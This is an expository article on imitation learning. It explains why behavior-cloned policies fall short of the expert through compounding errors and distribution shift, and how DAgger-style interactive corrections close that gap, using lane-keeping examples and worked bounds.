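# Optimality gaps in imitation learning and how requesting demonstrations on mistakes closes them

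## Imitation learning and the gap to the expert

Imitation learning trains a system to make a sequence of decisions by copying an *expert* that already makes them well, such as a human driver or another computer program. The system being trained is called the *learner*. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, most adults can keep a car in its lane, but hardly anyone can write a formula that scores steering well enough to train on. Engineers have also used it for helicopter flight, robot grasping and game playing, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats text generation by language models as imitation learning too.

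A learner trained to imitate an expert usually performs worse than the expert. One reason is that any system that learns from a limited number of examples makes some mistakes. The other is specific to sequential decisions, where one mistake changes the situation in which the learner must make its next decision.

### States, actions and return

Suppose, for example, that a car has to stay in its lane for one minute while a computer sets the steering angle ten times a second. The car's *state* at each decision is its position in the lane, its heading and speed, and the shape of the road ahead. The steering angle is the *action*. A *policy*, written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. The minute of driving is an *episode*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon* H, here 600 (older papers write T). The next state depends on the current state,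 the action and chance. A real system rarely has the full state and works from camera images, but much of the literature uses "state" loosely for whatever the policy takes as input.

Now give the car one point for every decision that leaves it in its lane. The total for the episode is the *return*, and J(π) stands for its average over many episodes:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where r₁ is the reward for the first decision, and the average runs over the states that come up when π itself does the steering. The learner never sees these points. It gets the expert's actions and nothing else, and the points serve only to judge the result.

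A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and H is the length of the answer. Papers on language models call the expert the teacher and the learner the student.

The *optimality gap* is J(expert) − J(learner). If the human driver averages 594 points and the learner 540, the gap is 54. The name is slightly misleading, because the gap is measured against the expert rather than the best possible policy. A flawless driver would score 600, so this expert falls 6 points short of optimal, as would a learner with a gap of zero. Foster and colleagues, who call the gap "rollout regret", allow the expert to be any policy. Copying the expert more faithfully can shrink the gap, but it can't be relied on to remove the expert's own shortfall, because a perfect copy repeats the expert's mistakes.

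### Behavior cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavior cloning*. The expert drives n episodes, a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took there, and the engineer treats the resulting nH pairs as a supervised learning problem, just as if the states were photographs and the actions their captions. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the basic version picks the policy that disagrees with the recordings least often:

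π̂ = the π in Π that minimizes (1/nH) · (number of recorded states s where π(s) differs from the expert's action).

For continuous actions such as steering angles, one would use squared error instead, and for a policy that outputs probabilities, the log-probability of the expert's action. The learner doesn't have to drive during training, and the expert doesn't have to answer questions afterwards. This convenience helps explain why behavior cloning remains a standard approach for training robot policies, as *Q-OIL* (2026) describes it.

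The symbol Π denotes the *policy class*, the set of policies from which training can choose. For a neural network of fixed shape, each setting of the weights is one policy in this class. *Realizability* is the assumption that the expert's policy belongs to Π, so that some setting of the weights would reproduce the expert in every state. Suppose the driver checks the mirror and moves over for a motorcycle coming up behind, while the learner has only a forward camera. Realizability then fails, which is called *misspecification*, and no setting of the weights can reproduce the driver, however long the recordings. Even when realizability holds, a limited set of recordings may not be enough to identify the expert's policy.

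### Distribution shift

A supervised learning model that makes few errors on its training examples will, given enough of them, make few errors on new examples, provided that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. A photo classifier can meet that condition because a wrong caption on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) identifies why a steering policy can't meet it: the learned policy influences the inputs on which it is later tested.

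Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for the distribution of states that policy π visits, averaged over the episode. Behavior cloning minimizes error under the expert's distribution, but the learner's return depends on its error under its own distribution. The difference between the two distributions is called *distribution shift*. In the car, it begins with a small steering error that leaves the car twenty centimeters to the left of anywhere the human drove. The recordings don't cover this position, so the network's output there is a guess extrapolated from other positions. If that guess is to drive straight on, the next state is even less like the recorded ones.

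The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* give a three-state example that adapts easily to the car. At the start of the minute, the correct action puts the car in the lane, where every decision earns a point, and the wrong one puts it on the verge, where no decision does. The expert always joins the lane correctly, so the verge never appears in the recordings. Suppose the cloned policy gets the first action wrong 6 percent of the time, copies the expert perfectly once in the lane, and on the verge happens to output an action that keeps the car there. On the expert's states, it disagrees with the expert on one decision in 10,000. Yet 6 percent of its episodes earn nothing, so the optimality gap is 36 points out of 600. In the worst case, such losses grow with the square of the horizon.

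Training cannot simply minimize the error under the learner's own distribution from the start, because nobody knows that distribution in advance. Ross and colleagues explain that when the dynamics are unknown, one can sample it only by running the policy, and every change to the policy changes the distribution. A fixed set of recordings does not show this distribution directly.

### ALVINN

The problem dates back to the beginning of neural-network driving. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of having it imitate a person. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the vehicle back to the center of the road. The trained network drove a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half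 a meter per second. The image generator varied the vehicle's position relative to the road center, so the training data included off-center views.

Pomerleau already planned to train the network on a human driver instead, and he foresaw that the data would lack examples of recovery. He wrote that the network must "not solely be shown examples of accurate driving ...". A competent driver provides very few such examples because they rarely make mistakes.

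Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, carried out the plan with a smaller network, which had 960 inputs for a 30-by-32-pixel image, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions. A person drove at about four miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network trained on the live camera image and the current steering direction. To supply the missing examples of recovery, software turned each image into 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared off course. A simple steering model then calculated the turn that would bring the van from the imagined position to the point the driver had been heading for. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a variant with sideways shifts only, seven to each side in steps of 0.25 meters.

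The resulting networks drove on dirt tracks, a bicycle path and a lined two-lane highway, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Neither paper reports a run without the altered images, so exactly how much they helped is unknown. The method also depends on the geometry of road following, which gives both the view from a position the van never occupied and the right response to it, and there is no comparable formula for other tasks, such as recovering when a robot has half-dropped a cup.

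One of ALVINN's failures came from a change in its surroundings between training and testing. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When Pomerleau sent the van back the other way, with the ditch now on the left, it swerved from side to side. The distribution shift that matters most in imitation learning can occur even when the road stays the same, because the learner's own actions produce the unfamiliar view.

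### Lower error, worse driving

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect in lane keeping. The researchers trained three steering policies at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot. One policy learned only from recorded human driving. The other two practiced in simulators built from such recordings and received a target action in each state they reached. The targets came from a model that was also given a later part of the human's drive, so it could plot a path back to where the human ended up.

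The purely cloned policy had the lowest trajectory error on held-out recordings, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two policies, but it drove worst in a separate driving simulator. Each simulator test started the car slightly off position. The cloned policy settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 scenarios and completed 8 of 20 lane changes, while the other two passed all 24 lane-position tests and completed 20 and 19 lane changes. Some of the difference may come from the other two policies' simulator training, which also exposed them to effects such as delayed steering and wind.

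*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from adapting a newer openpilot model. Of the variants tried, longer training on human driving logs added the most at-fault failures, meaning collisions or departures from the road, even though it had the lowest error on recorded data in its group. Its effect on the overall driving score was too small to distinguish from noise, so the result is better evidence that longer cloning doesn't help than that it does harm. Removing data gave clearer evidence. The final policy's score of 0.907 out of 1 fell by 0.117 without the examples that showed how to recover from positions the policy itself had reached, and by 0.063 without recorded frames seen from an artificially displaced position, which closely resemble Pomerleau's shifted images.

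### Three kinds of expert data

If recordings of good driving lack recoveries, the remedy is to collect the expert's actions in states the recordings don't cover. Methods for doing this differ mainly in whose actions lead to those states.

| Kind of data | Who steers | Whose actions lead to the states | What it records in the lane example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recorded demonstration | The expert throughout | The expert's | A minute of well-centered driving |
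| Single answer | The learner | The learner's | "Steer right here", while the car goes on drifting |
| Takeover | The learner, then the expert | The learner's up to the handover, the expert's after it | The drive from the lane edge back to the center |

Behavior cloning uses full demonstrations, and learning from such recordings alone is called *passive imitation*. Once the learner has strayed, the recording is a poor substitute for advice because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it was made at a different place on the road and a different time, with the surrounding cars arranged differently.

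The learner can ask the expert for a single action at a time. The expert says what it would do in the state the learner has reached, but the learner's own action still moves the car. One episode can yield 600 such answers, all for states the learner visits. DAgger, the standard algorithm of this kind, collects these answers over several rounds and retrains on everything gathered so far. The expert doesn't correct the car while the answers are being collected, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a road.

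In a takeover, the expert drives, which ends the drift and shows the learner a whole recovery. The rule or person that decides when control passes is called the *gate*. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish robots that request help from humans who step in on their own judgment. They also advise recording the segments before, during and after an intervention separately. In the car example, cloning the whole episode would train the learner to reproduce its own drift toward the edge. *Q-OIL* reports evidence against the common assumption that people merely react to how poor the robot's behavior is at that instant, so the moment of a human takeover is not a simple signal that the latest action was bad.

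Answers and takeovers are both *corrections*, and learning from them is *interactive imitation*. The categories can mix. *PredActor* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, distinguishes who visits a state, who supplies the action for it, and whether the example is stored as training data. Its procedure starts a teacher program from states the learner has reached and stores the teacher's continuation, which amounts to a takeover without a human.

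Recorded demonstrations can come from an archive, but corrections require an expert who is available when the learner reaches states that nobody could list beforehand. Because a person's time is expensive, the expert is often a program. *Interactive Imitation Learning* describes an off-road racing car whose expert was a planning program with expensive, accurate sensors, while the learner had only cheap ones. Such an expert can give as many corrections as needed, but it acts on information the learner does not have, so realizability may fail.

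## How small errors grow into a large gap

Corrections take more trouble to collect than recordings, so an engineer needs to know how much return a learner can lose without them. The classical answer comes from Ross and Bagnell, who showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues later restated the result in a simple form. It assumes that each decision earns between 0 and 1 points and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of decisions in expert episodes at which the learner would have acted differently. Then

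J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ εH²,

where π_E is the expert's policy and π the learner's. (Ross and colleagues count costs instead of points, which flips the signs and changes nothing else.)

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the expert and the learner drive two identical cars from the same starting position, and the same gusts of wind hit both cars at the same moments. Until the two drivers first disagree, the cars pass through the same states and earn the same points. So any loss occurs at or after the first disagreement.

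Let ε_h be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert in the state the expert reaches at decision h. The first disagreement happens at decision h with probability at most ε_h, because the learner has matched the expert until then and is in the same state. The average of ε₁, …, ε_H is ε, so they add up to εH, and the probability that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point in the episode is at most εH.

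The recordings contain nothing about what the learner will do next, so the derivation assumes the worst: the learner earns no more points, while the expert earns a full point every time. Counting decision h itself, H − h + 1 decisions remain. Hence

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε₁·H + ε₂·(H − 1) + … + ε_H·1 ≤ (ε₁ + … + ε_H)·H = εH².

One factor of H is the number of chances to make an error, and the other comes from the number of decisions that a single error can spoil. A photo classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the others, so its expected number of errors over H photographs is εH.

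If the learner is equally likely to err at every decision, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), gives εH(H − 1)/2 because it counts no loss for the decision at which the error happens. Both are still quadratic in H.

No learner can lose more than H points, so the bound is uninformative once εH reaches 1. The worst-case loss grows quadratically with H only up to horizons of about 1/ε. In much longer episodes, the learner can lose nearly all H points, so the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H.

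### An example that reaches the bound

In some problems a learner loses exactly εH², so a more careful argument can't give a smaller bound, even though the assumption that the learner earns nothing after its first error looks too pessimistic.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example called Cliff. In the starting state, one action is safe and the other takes the learner over an edge, into a state that it can never leave and that earns nothing. The expert always chooses the safe action. The learner chooses the wrong one with probability εH and copies the expert everywhere else. Its error rate, averaged over the H decisions of an expert episode, is only ε. But with probability εH it loses all H points that the expert would earn, so the gap is εH · H = εH².

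The same calculation gives an average loss of 0.0001 × 600² = 36 points for the car that sometimes ended up on the verge. Ross and colleagues quote a similar example from the 2010 paper, in which the learner incurs the expert's normal cost with probability 1 − εH and the maximum cost of H otherwise.

All the errors in Cliff fall on the first decision, which is artificial, but quadratic growth doesn't depend on that. An older example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues also cite, concerns a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. In training, the previous item is always correct, and the learner errs with probability ε. When it runs alone, it has to use its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes is

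H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

For small ε, this is close to εH²/2. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 items, it comes to 28.7 mistakes, compared with the one mistake expected from the training error. The formula results if every error switches the learner between a right and a wrong track, so that a second error undoes the first.

These results all treat each action as either right or wrong. Training with a different loss can remove the quadratic term, but in continuous control the gap can grow exponentially with the horizon.

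### The cost of not getting back

How close a learner's loss comes to the worst case depends on what happens after an error. Suppose a car with ε = 0.01 and H = 100 loses one point for every decision that leaves it off course, including the error itself.

If the car is always back on course at the next decision, each of the 100 decisions costs 0.01 points on average, and the expected loss is 1 point. If it never gets back, it is still on course after t decisions with probability 0.99^t, so the expected loss is

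(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.2 points.

The two cars have the same error rate on the expert's states, so an engineer who tested both policies on held-out recordings would find no difference between them.

The same calculation for other horizons, and for a car that is off course for ten decisions after each error, gives these expected losses:

| Decisions spent off course after an error | H = 50 | H = 100 | H = 200 |
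|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| All the rest | 10.9 | 37.2 | 114.3 |

Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the loss for a car that gets back, even if getting back takes ten decisions, and more than triples it for a car that never does. At a much lower error rate, the loss for the car that never gets back would nearly quadruple, but here 87 percent of the 200-decision episodes go wrong before the end, and the maximum possible loss limits the increase. At H = 100, the bound εH² equals 100 points, the most a learner can lose. A learner with this error rate would lose that much only if it always erred at the first decision and never erred on the expert's states after that.

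A learner may fail to recover from a mistake because recovery is impossible, as in Cliff, or because it hasn't learned how, even though recovery is often easy, as in driving. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to brake from human driving. A person who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the network can predict the recorded action very well by repeating the previous one. When it then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because its previous action was "brake", whereas a human driver would release the pedal.

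### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula for the gap can separate these two kinds of failure. The *performance difference lemma*, which Swamy and colleagues trace to Kakade and Langford in 2002, evaluates each of the learner's actions by how the episode would have continued if the expert had taken over right afterwards.

Let Q_h^E(s, a) be the expected return from decision h to the end of the episode if the car is in state s, takes action a, and has the expert at the wheel from then on. Let V_h^E(s) be the same quantity when the expert also chooses the action at decision h. This second function is the expert's *value function*. The difference V_h^E(s) − Q_h^E(s, a) is the price of taking action a once and then handing over. According to the lemma,

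J(π_E) − J(π) = the sum over h = 1, …, H of E[V_h^E(s_h) − Q_h^E(s_h, π(s_h))],

where the states s₁, …, s_H are those that come up when the *learner* drives.

The proof is short, and Ross and colleagues use it for one of their own theorems. Let J_h be the average return when the learner makes the first h decisions and the expert makes the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's return and J_H is the learner's, so the gap is

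J_0 − J_H = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H).

The two returns in each bracket differ only in who makes one decision. In both returns in J_{h−1} − J_h, the learner drives before decision h and the expert drives after it. The bracket is therefore the average return lost by taking the learner's action instead of the expert's at decision h, over the states the learner's driving reaches.

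Every term in the sum concerns a state the learner visits, so the sum doesn't depend on how well the learner would copy the expert in states that only the expert visits. Behavior cloning doesn't measure the terms for states that the learner visits but the expert doesn't.

The lemma divides the car's loss of 37.2 points among its decisions differently depending on whether the car can recover from an error. If the car goes over a cliff, the lemma assigns the whole loss from the fall to the error that caused it, because even the expert could do no better at the bottom. The car falls in 63 percent of episodes and loses about 59 points per fall on average. If the car is instead on the verge and could return to the lane at any decision, the original error accounts for just 1 point, because the expert would steer back immediately. The learner then loses another point for each decision at which it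 stays on the verge. Its loss consists of about 37 one-point errors per episode, nearly all in states that never appear in the recordings. The learner errs 1 percent of the time in the expert's states and 37 percent in its own.

Swamy and colleagues also use a reversed version of the lemma, which averages over the expert's states but scores each action by how the *learner* would continue. An engineer can sample those states from the recordings, but the learner can lose up to H points by never repairing an error that the expert would repair in one step. With a loss of up to H points per error and an error rate of ε over H decisions, the reversed lemma again gives a bound of εH².

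### Recoverability

The largest price that can occur in the lemma measures how forgiving a task is. *Recoverability*, written μ, is

μ = the largest value of V_h^E(s) − Q_h^E(s, a),

taken over all decisions h, all actions a and all states s that the learner can reach. It is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. A small μ means that errors are cheap to repair. (Ross and colleagues write u for this quantity, and Swamy and colleagues write H, which here stands for the horizon.)

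Let δ be the learner's error rate on its *own* states. In the lemma's sum, a decision at which the learner agrees with the expert contributes nothing, and a disagreement contributes at most μ. Therefore

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μδH.

When μ stays the same as episodes get longer, this bound is linear in H. When one error can ruin the rest of an episode, μ is about as large as H, and the bound becomes δH². Recoverability determines whether a low error rate on the learner's own states is enough to prevent quadratic growth. Bagnell and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A walker might misstep equally often in both places, but on the field the next step corrects the mistake.

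Swamy and colleagues give a sufficient condition for μ to be small. It holds if any action, followed by k − 1 expert decisions, leads to the same distribution of states as k expert decisions. A wrong action then loses at most k points, because its effect has worn off after k decisions. The condition isn't necessary, because μ measures lost points rather than recovery time. A car that takes 50 decisions to return to the exact center of its lane, but loses only a hundredth of a point at each, loses half a point in total.

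Recoverability also depends on how performance is scored. Ross and colleagues note that if the score counts agreement with the expert, μ is at most 1, because after one disagreement the expert takes over and agrees with itself. Every task then has a linear bound, even Cliff. But a learner at the bottom of the cliff gets full marks for agreement if it does what the expert would do there, even though it earns no points in the task itself. A guarantee about imitation errors carries over to the task only if μ is also small when measured in the task's own points.

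### One step, k steps, never

A small μ does not rescue behavior cloning. The bound μδH contains the error rate on the learner's own states, and recordings of the expert leave that rate unconstrained. Spencer and colleagues show this with three small problems. In each of them, one good state costs nothing and every other state costs 1 point per decision. The expert takes action a₁ in the good state, which keeps it there, and would take a₂ anywhere else. Its recordings contain only a₁, so a network that outputs a₁ everywhere fits them perfectly. The problems differ in how long a₂ takes to lead back to the good state, and the worst-case gaps, up to constant factors, are as follows:

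| The expert's way back | Behavior cloning | DAgger, which asks the expert in the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| One step | εH² | εH |
| k steps | εH² | kεH |
| None | εH² | εH² |

Cloning has the same worst case in every row because the learner never sees the expert recover. Asking the expert what to do in off-course states gives the learner the missing action, a₂. When recovery takes longer, each remaining error loses more points, up to k, so the advantage of asking shrinks. It disappears once k is as large as the horizon.

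The table treats ε as fixed, even though training might lower it. Spencer and colleagues mainly have in mind learners that cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. If the learner can represent it (realizability) and there are enough recordings to bring ε close to zero, the gap on the expert's side of the table closes as well, because a learner that never leaves the expert's path does not need to know how to return to it.

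Cloning can also avoid quadratic growth if the expert visits the states the learner will reach. If the learner reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Substituting this for δ bounds the gap by μCεH. Spencer and colleagues combine this with the classical result, so the gap is at most the smaller of μCεH and εH². An expert driver who sometimes drifts to the edge of the road and steers back keeps C finite, whereas C is infinite if the expert never reaches the edge but the learner does.

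Practical tasks may not come near the worst case. Spencer and colleagues cloned trained controllers on seven standard simulated control tasks, using 25 expert episodes for each. The clone matched the expert's score of 500 at balancing a pole and averaged 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 with a one-legged hopping robot. The largest gap was with a four-legged robot, at 3,353 to 4,186, and those scores varied a great deal between runs. The researchers attribute these good results to easy benchmarks, which they think do not reproduce the compounding errors that engineers encounter in real driving.

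### When there is no way back

The last row of the table shows a limit on what corrections can achieve. Ross and colleagues had already pointed out that if μ grows with the horizon, their guarantee for training on the learner's own states is no better than the one for cloning. This could be because the guarantee is loose or because the problem itself is hard. Swamy and colleagues resolved this by proving lower bounds, which show how large the gap can actually be.

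They sort imitation methods by what the method compares between learner and expert. Instead of an error rate they use a broader measure of mismatch, written η here. An adversary looks for the function of states and actions on which the learner and the expert differ most, and η is the difference per decision that it finds. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

| What the method compares | Runs the learner? | Asks the expert? | The gap is at most | Some problems have a gap of |
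|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the expert's states, as in behavior cloning | No | No | ηH² | ηH² |
| Actions in the learner's states, as in DAgger | Yes | Yes | μηH | ηH |
| Rewards over whole episodes | Yes | No | ηH | ηH |

The bounds in the first row hold for every method that compares actions on recorded states, so a better algorithm of this type cannot avoid the quadratic worst case. The method in the last row has a linear bound without any questions to the expert, but its search is harder. If a task has 100 decisions with two actions each, and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible episodes to compare, while methods that compare actions make only 100 separate choices between two options.

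None of this helps when errors are permanent. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a problem that has two states, one good and one bad. The expert always stays in the good state. A wrong action leads to the bad state, where the only available action leads back to the bad state. An expert asked for advice there can name only the action the learner is already taking. The learner's error rate in the bad state is therefore zero, but it still loses a point at every decision there. With an error rate of 0.01 in the good state and 100 decisions, the expected loss is 36.6 points, or the familiar 37.2 if the decision at which the error happens also counts.

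The gap therefore still grows quadratically even when the engineer measures the learner's errors in every state it reaches. This is consistent with the linear entries in the table, because the adversary can choose a function that penalizes the bad state heavily, so a small η already requires very few errors. Swamy and colleagues conclude that in such a problem the error rate has to fall in proportion to 1/H for the gap to grow only linearly. Keeping the total loss constant requires an even lower error rate. To lose no more than 1 point on average over 100 decisions, the learner can make only about one error in 5,000 decisions in the good state, and over 200 decisions, only about one in 20,000.

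## Training on expert answers in the states the learner reaches

Training on the states the recordings don't cover would reduce errors there, but those states change whenever the policy does. One solution is to alternate between driving and training. The learner drives for a while, the expert gives answers for the states it reached, and the learner retrains on those answers before driving again.

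### Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed two such methods in 2010. *Forward training* learns a separate policy for every decision in the episode. The expert makes the first decision in many episodes, and supervised learning turns these examples into a policy π₁. Then π₁ makes the first decision in each new episode, the expert makes the second, and the expert's choices train π₂. Next, π₁ and π₂ make the first two decisions and the expert makes the third, and so on until the last policy, π_H, is trained. Each policy meets the same distribution of states in use as in training, because the policies before it no longer change. For example, if π₁ steers a car too far to the left, π₂ learns from the expert's corrections to that error.

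*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calls training a separate policy for each time step a simple fix when data are plentiful and episodes are short. One minute of lane keeping at ten decisions per second would take 600 policies, each trained on its own data. Ross and colleagues point out that training also can't stop early, because the remaining time steps would have no policy.

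*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses one policy for the whole episode, a mixture that randomly picks which of its component policies chooses each action. At the start, the expert has all the probability. In each round, the engineer trains a new policy on the expert's answers in the states the current mixture visits, then moves a little probability from the expert to the new policy. With a step size of α, the expert's share after n rounds is (1 − α)ⁿ, so α = 0.1 leaves 12 percent after 20 rounds. At the end, the engineer removes the expert and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Ross and Bagnell's near-linear guarantee requires α of order 1/H² and slightly more than H² rounds. The finished controller draws some of its actions from early, poor policies, which can make it unstable.

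### The DAgger loop

DAgger avoids both problems by keeping every answer the expert has ever given and training a single policy on all of them. Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the car follow π_i = β_i π_E + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At every decision, a weighted coin picks the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's action otherwise.
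3. Run π_i for one or more episodes and record the states it visits.
4. Ask the expert for its action in each of these states, whoever was steering at the time.
5. Add the new pairs of state and answer to D.
6. Train π̂_{i+1} on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, test the policies on fresh episodes and keep the best one.

The mixing weight β usually starts at 1, so the first round records only the expert and no starting policy is needed. After that it can shrink geometrically, for example by half in each round, or drop straight to 0. Keeping the expert partly in control for a few rounds helps because the first policies make many mistakes and would otherwise fill the dataset with states that later policies never visit. But β has to fall eventually, because the finished policy will drive alone, and a car that gets half its actions from an expert doesn't visit the same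 states. DAgger with β fixed at 1 is just behavior cloning. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds goes to 0.

Suppose the lane-keeping car uses β = 1 in the first round and β = 0 from then on. The human drives for a minute, and nearly all of the 600 recorded pairs come from the middle of the lane. The policy trained on them drives the second round. After 15 seconds, a small error leaves the car 20 centimeters to the left, a position the recordings don't cover, and it drifts onto the verge and into a field. Throughout the round, the human turns a steering wheel that doesn't control the car, and the recorder stores "steer right" for the remaining 450 decisions. After both rounds, D holds 1,200 pairs.

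The next policy has learned to steer right when it is too far left. In the third round it drifts left, steers back and overshoots, because it has few examples from the right-hand side of the lane. The human answers "gently left", and another 600 pairs go into D, so the fourth policy has examples from both sides. The human's answers from when the car was in the field no longer help a car that stays on the road, but they stay in D, so every later policy still has to fit them.

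### Regret and the proof

Nothing so far guarantees that the alternation settles down, since new policies could keep making new kinds of mistakes. Ross and colleagues ruled out this possibility by treating DAgger as a game from *online learning*, a branch of learning theory. In each round, a player commits to a policy. An opponent, who can see this choice, then picks a loss function that assigns a loss to every policy the player could have chosen, and the player incurs the loss of the chosen one. In DAgger, policy π̂_i determines which states come up in round i, and the loss ℓ_i(π) is the error rate that policy π would have in those states.

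*Regret* compares what the player paid with what the best single policy would have paid in the same rounds. Averaged over N rounds, it is

γ_N = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(π̂₁) + … + ℓ_N(π̂_N)] − ε_N,

where ε_N = the minimum over π in Π of (1/N) · [ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)].

Suppose the learner's policies disagree with the expert on 30, 10 and 5 percent of decisions in three successive rounds, an average of 15 percent. In hindsight, one policy would have disagreed with the expert on 2, 4 and 6 percent of decisions on the same three sets of states, an average of 4 percent. The average regret is the difference, 11 percentage points.

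An algorithm has *no regret* if γ_N goes to 0 as N grows, whatever the opponent does. Follow-the-Leader achieves this for suitable losses by playing, in each round, the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. DAgger does the same in step 6 when it trains on all of D. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola, the average regret falls roughly as 1/N. For losses that are merely convex, *Interactive Imitation Learning* adds a penalty on complicated policies and gets a rate of 1/√N.

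For the rest of the proof, we use the version in which the learner acts alone, and we ignore the first round because its effect on the average shrinks as 1/N.

1. When π̂_i drives alone, ℓ_i(π̂_i) is its error rate on the states it causes itself.
2. By the definition of regret, the average of these error rates over all rounds is ε_N + γ_N.
3. The smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one of the policies has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.
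4. By the performance difference lemma, an error rate of δ on the learner's own states costs at most μδH points, where μ is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

Therefore, for the best policy π̂ of the run,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ μH(ε_N + γ_N).

After about μH rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, the regret adds only a constant to the gap, which is about μHε_N. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one drawn at random at the start of each episode, but not necessarily the last. According to the textbook chapter, the last policy is often good enough in practice.

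If the expert still makes some of the decisions, the states in round i aren't exactly those the learner would reach alone. The difference is bounded by the chance that the expert makes at least one decision in an episode, which is at most Hβ_i. With H = 600 and β halving each round, that chance is still 44 percent in round 11 but only about 1 in 1,700 in round 21. Over all rounds, the mixing adds about 22/N to the bound on the error rate. If β shrinks by only a tenth per round, it adds about 141/N, so a cautious handover takes many more rounds.

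The bound above also assumes that each round supplies unlimited data. With m episodes per round, Ross and colleagues replace ε_N with the error on the training data and add a term of √(2 ln(1/p)/(mN)), where p is the probability that the guarantee fails. For the lane-keeping car and p = 0.05, this term drops below one error per episode only after 2.2 million episodes. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis for strongly convex losses would reduce the requirement to a number that grows only slightly faster than H, but the theorem would still be more useful for explaining why the method works than for estimating how much data it needs.

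The error rate itself isn't convex, because it jumps when a small change in the weights flips an action, so DAgger trains on a smooth substitute such as squared error. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that for the raw error rate, no method of picking one policy from Π in each round can guarantee that regret vanishes. For example, suppose Π contains only "always left" and "always right". The expert starts by going left. After a first step to the left, its answer is "right" for the rest of the episode, and after a first step to the right, its answer is "left". Either policy, when run, is wrong at every decision after the first. Yet on all the states collected so far, one of the two policies is right at least half the time, so the average regret never falls below 1/2 − 1/H. Li and Zhang's remedy is to choose randomly between the policies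 at every decision. In this example, a coin toss is wrong half the time, about as often as the better fixed policy would be on the same states.

Deep networks don't have convex losses either. The textbook chapter says that formal results exist only for models such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but that the approach also works remarkably well with other models.

### The error on the aggregated data

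The ε in the behavior cloning bound is the error rate on the expert's states, whereas the ε_N in DAgger's bound is the lowest error rate that any single policy in Π can reach on the states from all rounds together, including the verge and the field. These states are often harder. Suppose the best policy errs on 0.5 percent of decisions near the center of the lane and 5 percent elsewhere, and a third of the aggregated data comes from elsewhere. Then ε_N is 2 percent, four times the error rate on the expert's states. DAgger's bound is still better in this case. With μ = 2, its gap is at most 2 × 600 × 0.02 = 24 points, while the cloning bound is 0.005 × 600² = 1,800 points, more than the 600 available.

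The advantage depends on ε_N staying small, which the theorem doesn't ensure. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* states the guarantee as either the supervised learning problem becoming too hard or one of the policies imitating the expert well. Gao and colleagues likewise stress that the improved bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states.

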